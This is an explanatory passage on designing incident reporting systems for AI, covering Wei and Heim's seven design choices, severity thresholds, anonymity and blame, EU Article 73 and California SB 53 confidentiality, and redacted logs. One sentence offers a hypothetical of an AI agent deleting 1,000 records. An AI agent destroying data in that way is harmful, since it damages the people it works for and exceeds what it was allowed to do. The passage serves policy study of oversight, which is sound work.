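Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, which types of incident it covers, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The list does not include whether a bug caused the incident. Several of the choices affect how much companies will disclose.

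A reporting system that accepts everything can receive too many reports to handle. Product complaints may draw attention away from dangerous failures, and a company afraid of penalties may report every crash as a precaution. Companies may also have to report the same event many times. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. Article 73 limits this problem by requiring less reporting for systems already covered by equivalent duties under other EU laws.

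Exempting failures caused by bugs would reduce the number of reports, but a company would have to investigate each incident before knowing whether the exemption applied. A threshold based on severity is easier to use, because a company can tell that a patient died, or that an agent deleted 1,000 records rather than one, without first finding the cause.

Fear of blame is a stronger objection. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and other aviation workers report hazards, has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system because it doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes reporters' identities, and the regulator generally can't use the reports for enforcement. In another survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

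Protection doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined a similar scheme, also run by NASA. AI companies compete fiercely and may be just as reluctant to join.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several aims for the EU's reporting duty, including early warning and accountability. Wei and Heim think one system can rarely serve both, since people report less freely to an authority that may punish them, so they suggest separate systems. For AI agents, a regulator could require reports of serious harm, and a body that cannot issue fines could collect voluntary reports of near misses. Analysts should count the two kinds of report separately, because a rise in voluntary reports may only mean that more people trust the system.

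Publishing the details of an incident can expose customers' private messages or help future attackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. This confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, but buyers won't be able to tell which company's model was involved in an incident.

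Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs and the exact version of the system, while developers keep the full records for investigators who request them. A public safety record could contain only the outcome, date, version and amount of use, which would be enough to calculate an incident rate without exposing customers' messages. Companies might still respond by keeping fewer records. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits sometimes do this on purpose, which would leave even an independent investigator with little to examine.
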